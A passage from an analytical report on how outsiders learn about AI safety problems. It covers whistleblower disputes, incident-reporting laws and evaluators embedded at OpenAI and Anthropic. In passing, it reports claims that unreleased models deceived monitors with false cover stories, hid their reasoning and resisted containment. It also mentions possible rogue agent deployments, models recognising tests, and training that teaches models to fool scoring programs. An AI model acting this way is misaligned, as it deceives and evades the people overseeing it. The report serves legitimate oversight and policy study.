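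OpenAI and the researchers contradict each other most directly on the rules. The company says its policies were clear, but the letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. A dated copy of the rules, along with the findings of OpenAI's inquiry into the three, would probably settle this. OpenAI had offered no further evidence by 12 October, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch, Turner and another advocate for whistleblowers.

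Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, but neither side's account quite fits that description. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on information, while they say their work was authorised.

The law would probably not protect the dismissed employees as whistleblowers. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that existing law protects Californian employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to the press or to private third parties. He knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

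Bullock has a reasonable case, because a private organisation does not answer to the public and might leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. But a specialist evaluator may understand a technical warning that a government office would misread or pass to the wrong agency, as happened with the Titan submersible. A narrower rule could protect employees who talk to an evaluator about the subject the company has already invited it to examine.

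When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not revealed what information the three had shared or named the organisation that received it. Bloomberg had reported that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could mean a harmless technical detail or a serious security risk. It is also unclear whether any of it concerned a danger that OpenAI had not disclosed. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a useful disclosure or a careless one.

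Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees. According to the letter, if conduct that was normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. This would also affect outside investigators, who rely on staff to tell them which records exist.

### Anonymous warnings about unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies,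 and whether to train new ones at all.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company confirmed or denied what the sources said about the tests.

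Two dozen sources are better than one, since a single employee might have a grudge or limited knowledge of events. But readers cannot tell how many of them work at each company, or how many ran a test themselves rather than heard about it. The phrase "many employees" is also vague. Korbak and colleagues do give one exact figure, the 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 petition about slowing AI development. Signing it does not mean that an employee considers a particular model unsafe, though. A staff survey like Boeing's could measure directly how many do.

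Part of the report matches public evidence. An unreleased Anthropic model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim that internal models are far ahead of public ones is credible. OpenAI had also published its finding that GPT-6 Astra, a released model, is harder to monitor than earlier ones. The claims about cover stories and failed containment are newer and more serious, and the report includes no transcript or test result to support them. System cards may describe such behaviour if the companies release these models, but otherwise outsiders may hear about it only from employees.

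### Documents, memories and opinions

The disclosures from AI companies differ widely in what they revealed and how well others could check it:

| Disclosure | Main new fact | Evidence | Would it have come out anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | OpenAI could cancel the equity of former staff who criticised it | Company documents | Perhaps later, in a lawsuit |
| GPT-4 test in India | Microsoft ran it before the safety board's review | Kokotajlo's word, then Microsoft's admission | Probably not |
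| "Right to Warn" letter | Almost none | – | – |
| Coxon | Staff check AI-written code less carefully | His word | Only from company records |
| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | His word, about work he leads | Perhaps, if a regulator asked |
| Dismissed researchers' letter | OpenAI wrote rules for the outside investigation as it went along | Their word | Perhaps, in a lawsuit |
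| Axios sources | Unreleased models deceive monitors and resist containment | Anonymous testimony | Partly, if the companies release the models |

Only the exit agreements resemble Frances Haugen's disclosure, because others could read the documents. Jeffrey Wigand relied on his memory, but he testified about particular conversations with tobacco executives, and company papers supported him. Coxon also spoke from experience, but the published accounts of his warning do not describe a particular meeting, test or decision that someone could check. He may have had good reasons, since an employee who takes documents or reveals confidential details risks a lawsuit.

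### What an insider's judgement is worth

Some critics think such warnings are exaggerated. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. Others suspect a commercial motive, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

Money is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he also attacked OpenAI, where he still had equity. A financial motive is more plausible for executives, although alarming statements can also hurt a company that is trying to sell shares. Senator Bernie Moreno made this point before Anthropic's stock market listing, in a letter quoted in *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026). He asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, how he could invite Americans to invest while warning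 them that the product might lead to their extinction.

A shared culture is harder to rule out. AI safety is a small field whose members move between the same few employers. Coxon and Korbak had each worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for such companies. People who already fear AI may be more likely to choose this work, and their colleagues may then strengthen that fear. This explanation is slightly weaker for Coxon, who worked on making models more capable rather than on safety.

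The effect on the evidence could be large. In the earlier illustration, an alarm raised the probability of danger from 10% to 53%, because insiders seldom raised one at a safe company. Suppose instead that a shared culture makes alarms common everywhere, so that insiders raise them at 60% of the dangerous companies and 40% of the safe ones:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.06 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 14%

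An alarm would then barely change the odds, and a second alarm from the same group would change them even less. Nobody knows which set of numbers better fits AI developers.

The usual reply to the critics is that company insiders have seen systems that nobody else has, and this does give them an advantage on some questions. Employees knew what the unreleased models could do in mathematics and hacking before the public did, and later events confirmed those abilities. They can also see how a model behaves when a test goes wrong.

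Insiders have much less of an advantage in estimating the chance of human extinction. Coxon thinks it more likely than not that humanity will lose control of AI, while Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at about a third. According to Moreno's letter, Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Hubinger puts the chance that all humans will die within a decade at more than 10%. These estimates are for four different outcomes, so comparing them does not show how far the four men disagree. No such event has happened, so nobody can check their record of predicting one.

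Morgan Dwyer, who represented OpenAI at the New York hearing, declined to give the council a figure for the chance of catastrophe. She said it did not matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, called the answer "flippant at best", but Dwyer had a point, since a regulator can ask for test results without settling on a figure.

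Insiders' judgement is most useful for deciding what information to request. After Coxon's testimony, a regulator could request records of how often people review AI-written code. After the Axios report, it could ask both companies for records of every internal test in which a model escaped its restrictions or misled its monitors. If the records contradicted the warnings, the companies would have good reason to produce them.

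## Which AI safety information outside oversight still misses

A frontier AI developer holds seven kinds of safety information: the abilities of unreleased models, the company's internal use of its models, reasoning traces, training data and methods, unreported test results, incidents and near misses, and staff objections to release decisions. Outsiders learn something about all seven, but mostly what the developer chooses to tell them. A regulator can ask for records of code reviews or failed containment tests because employees have mentioned them in public, but nobody outside the company knows to ask about much of the rest.

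### Unreleased models and internal deployment

Anyone can test a released model without its developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run.

Outsiders cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally unless the company grants access, and this internal deployment can begin long before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because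 it wants a larger role for evaluators like itself, but an unreleased research model was indeed behind most of the attack. METR (2026) also considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than a single assessment when a model goes public.

System cards have the same weakness, because developers usually publish them at release, after any internal use. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute may see a model earlier, but they depend on the developer's cooperation.

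Developers do publish some facts about unreleased models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that one, "Model 2", scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two earlier models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic had not released Model 2, and the several reasons he thought possible included that it was too specialised or too dangerous. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July.

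The closest past case is Boeing's stronger version of MCAS, which some FAA officials did not know about when they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. But Boeing could not deliver the 737 MAX to airlines until the FAA had certified it, whereas no American regulator has to approve an AI model before its developer uses it internally. An internal model can harm people outside the company before it has any customers.

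### Reasoning traces and training

Reasoning traces are the best available evidence of why a model did something, but developers often give the public only a summary of them. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw traces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR could not have reached that conclusion from system cards alone, because it also depended on how each company monitored its agents.

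The traces resemble the messages in which Boeing's chief technical pilot admitted that he had unknowingly misled regulators, because both were written before any inquiry began. But a lawyer could question the pilot about his messages under oath, while researchers do not know how faithfully a trace reflects the process that produced a model's actions.

Outsiders know even less about training. Bommasani and colleagues list data acquisition among the areas where the public lacks information, along with safety practices and testing before release. Training records matter for safety because a model can learn bad habits from the tasks its developer rewards. For example, if a scoring program can be fooled, training may teach the model to fool it.

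Volkswagen's engine software is a partial parallel because it also determined how a product behaved in and out of tests. Every affected car carried a copy of that software, but most leading American AI developers keep their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, on their own servers. Even someone with the weights could not tell from them which data or rewards had produced a particular behavior.

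### Unreported tests, incidents and objections

Merck's internal count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials is the obvious precedent for a company not reporting a test result. A much milder AI example comes from August 2026, when Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

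Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it suggested more certainty about the limit than the company had. Unlike Merck, Anthropic had shown its fuller analysis to an outsider who was free to point this out.

An outside reader can also catch plain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The argument drew on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation.

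The comparison with drug trials is imperfect because a death is an unambiguous result, while an AI model's score can change with the instructions, tools and computing time it receives. A public register also lists most drug trials, but no register lists the tests that AI developers run, so outsiders cannot notice when one goes unreported.

The nearest precedent for AI incidents and near misses is the injury reports that medical device makers sent to a little-known database. A patient or doctor had a chance of noticing that a device had failed, but the victim of an AI agent may notice nothing, as with the Australian Medicare portal. Near misses inside a developer's own systems have no outside victim.

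Objections to release decisions are the hardest safety information to see from outside. The engineers at Morton Thiokol who opposed the Challenger launch were overruled in a single evening, and a presidential commission later questioned everyone involved. AI developers announce that they have released a model but seldom say who argued against it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Without the company's records, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The comparison with Challenger is also weaker when AI staff's objections concern a forecast, since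 Thiokol's engineers could point to a particular seal and a particular temperature.

### What the developers do not know themselves

In most of the corporate cases, somebody inside could have stated the important fact in a sentence. GM took a decade to understand its faulty switch, but once its engineers suspected the switch, they could check it with a fish scale. AI developers have no equally simple instrument. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and found that their ability to help with AI research is also getting harder to measure. Apollo lists another difficulty, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test falsely reassures its developer.

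Outside evaluators can remain uncertain even with more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that neither they nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it together.

Even an honest company would therefore leave out a lot if it only had to report known dangers. Regulators also need access to the underlying records, because the company may have drawn the wrong conclusion from them, or none. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims that developers can control their models.

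### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of the list than any other American law in effect. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

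The law defines such incidents narrowly, and most of its categories require death or injury. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer could reasonably conclude that an agent's break-in at a government website meets none of these conditions. The summaries on internal use go to the state, not the public, and contain little if the developer has assessed little.

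New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets the deadlines:

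| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they would not have shortened the two months in which OpenAI had not noticed the Australian break-in. The AI Office does not have to publish the reports. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Under the code, developers should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not settle what that means in practice.

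The newest American measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump, whose preferred term for AI is "super intelligence", signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: the companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. He was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

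In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public documents showing that each company had kept its promises. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

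A zero may only mean that a company published nothing, and companies have good reasons not to advertise security measures. But this lack of public information is also the main flaw that Wang and colleagues found in the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor them or tell the public about progress. The 2026 accord improves on this by calling for outside auditors, but their reports go to the company's own board, and the accord does not require the board to share anything in them.

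### Who may report what, and to whom

Whistleblower law could cover some of what these reporting duties leave out. The main rules differ in whom they protect:

| Rule | Status | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company |
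| New York's general labour law | In force | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the AI Office, which has an anonymous online channel |
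| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in May 2025 | Employees; a similar proposal adds contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The government, or inside the company |

The Californian clause protects only people whose job is to manage risk, and only when the danger they report is very large. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people covered and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who builds training tasks and notices that they teach a model to cheat may not be covered. California's general law would still protect that engineer for reporting a crime or a breach of regulations, but what the engineer saw may be neither. Sayidali and colleagues note that SB 53 sets the threshold for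 danger at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

They prefer Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act because it has no such threshold. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would protect this person, since the warning would have described a danger rather than an offence. Under Grassley's bill, a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger would be enough. Federal law has used this standard for decades to protect government employees.

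Sayidali and colleagues campaign for such laws but see three gaps in the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. The original bill, the amendment and the draft were all still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

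Neither existing law nor Grassley's bill is written to cover an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. This gap is becoming more important because evaluators now see more of what happens inside developers than any regulator does.

### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. The work began the following month. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team consists of six people from METR and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio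 and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Such access could in principle reveal all seven kinds of information. Someone who works alongside the staff can read traces, ask which tests are missing from a system card, and hear who objected to a release. That person also learns what to ask for, which most outsiders in the corporate cases did not know.

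Outside reviewers may not be able to publish the information they see. An early example is METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much is missing but cannot check the reasoning based on it. They have to rely on METR's judgement much as they would on an insider's, although METR's reviewers do not work for the company.

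OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access its particular assessment needs. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer.

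Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also means that if an engineer tells an evaluator about an objection that nobody wrote down, the public will probably hear about it only if the company agrees.

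Developers can also end these arrangements. In the four-company pilot, METR let any company leave without explanation until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledges that it offered this exit to keep good relations with the companies, and that this aim also affected its judgement about redactions, as in the Hugging Face investigation. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

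Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Embedded evaluators also differ from the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them, because bank supervisors represent the government and a bank cannot remove them.

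Gyges is right about authority but underrates the effect of publicity. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and expected the company to revise its report as a result. Such criticism can embarrass a developer that wants to look responsible, but it would do little against one that had stopped caring how it looked or that ended the access before the criticism appeared.

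### The case for confidentiality

The companies have three arguments for keeping safety information private. The first is security. Anthropic notes that some of what it knows could help malicious actors, and a detailed account of how a model got around its safeguards might serve as instructions. Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives attackers more places to look for them. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses.

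Evaluators can reduce this risk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use code names. Security is therefore a good reason to limit who sees dangerous details, but not to withhold the number of incidents or the existence of a test.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment removed information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a commercial interest, but someone who fears a race between developers might request the same redactions for safety reasons. But evidence about how quickly AI is improving AI is also what the public most needs to judge that race. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without passing it to competitors.

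Companies also want their staff to be able to argue freely. Facebook gave this reason in 2021 for not sending senators its research on teenagers, and the concern was real, since its employees grew more guarded after the leak. If every objection to a release could end up in a newspaper, staff might stop writing objections down, and the next investigator would find less. But a company could protect individuals by withholding their names while still reporting how many staff formally opposed a release, on what grounds, and how managers answered them.

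None of these arguments requires a developer to be the only judge of what stays secret, yet for most of the list it still is:

| Kind of information | Present route to disclosure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of unreleased models | Developers' risk reports; evaluators with access | The developer chooses which models and scores to reveal, and when |
| Internal deployment | Summaries to California under SB 53; assessments by METR and Apollo | The public does not see the summaries, and developers can end the assessments |
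| Reasoning traces | Excerpts in reports; raw traces for some evaluators | The public cannot check the excerpts against the rest |
| Training data and methods | Partial accounts in system cards; selected records for evaluators | Trade secrecy covers most of it, including evidence about what training rewards |
| Tests run but not reported | Evaluators who compare private and public reports; whistleblowers | No register of tests exists, so outsiders cannot tell what is missing |
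| Incidents and near misses | Reports to California and the EU, and to New York from 2027; victims; voluntary notices | Many fall below the legal thresholds, and developers fail to notice others |
| Objections to release decisions | Whistleblowers, resignations and leaks | Protection is patchy, and OpenAI's terms restrict what Apollo can publish from talking to staff |
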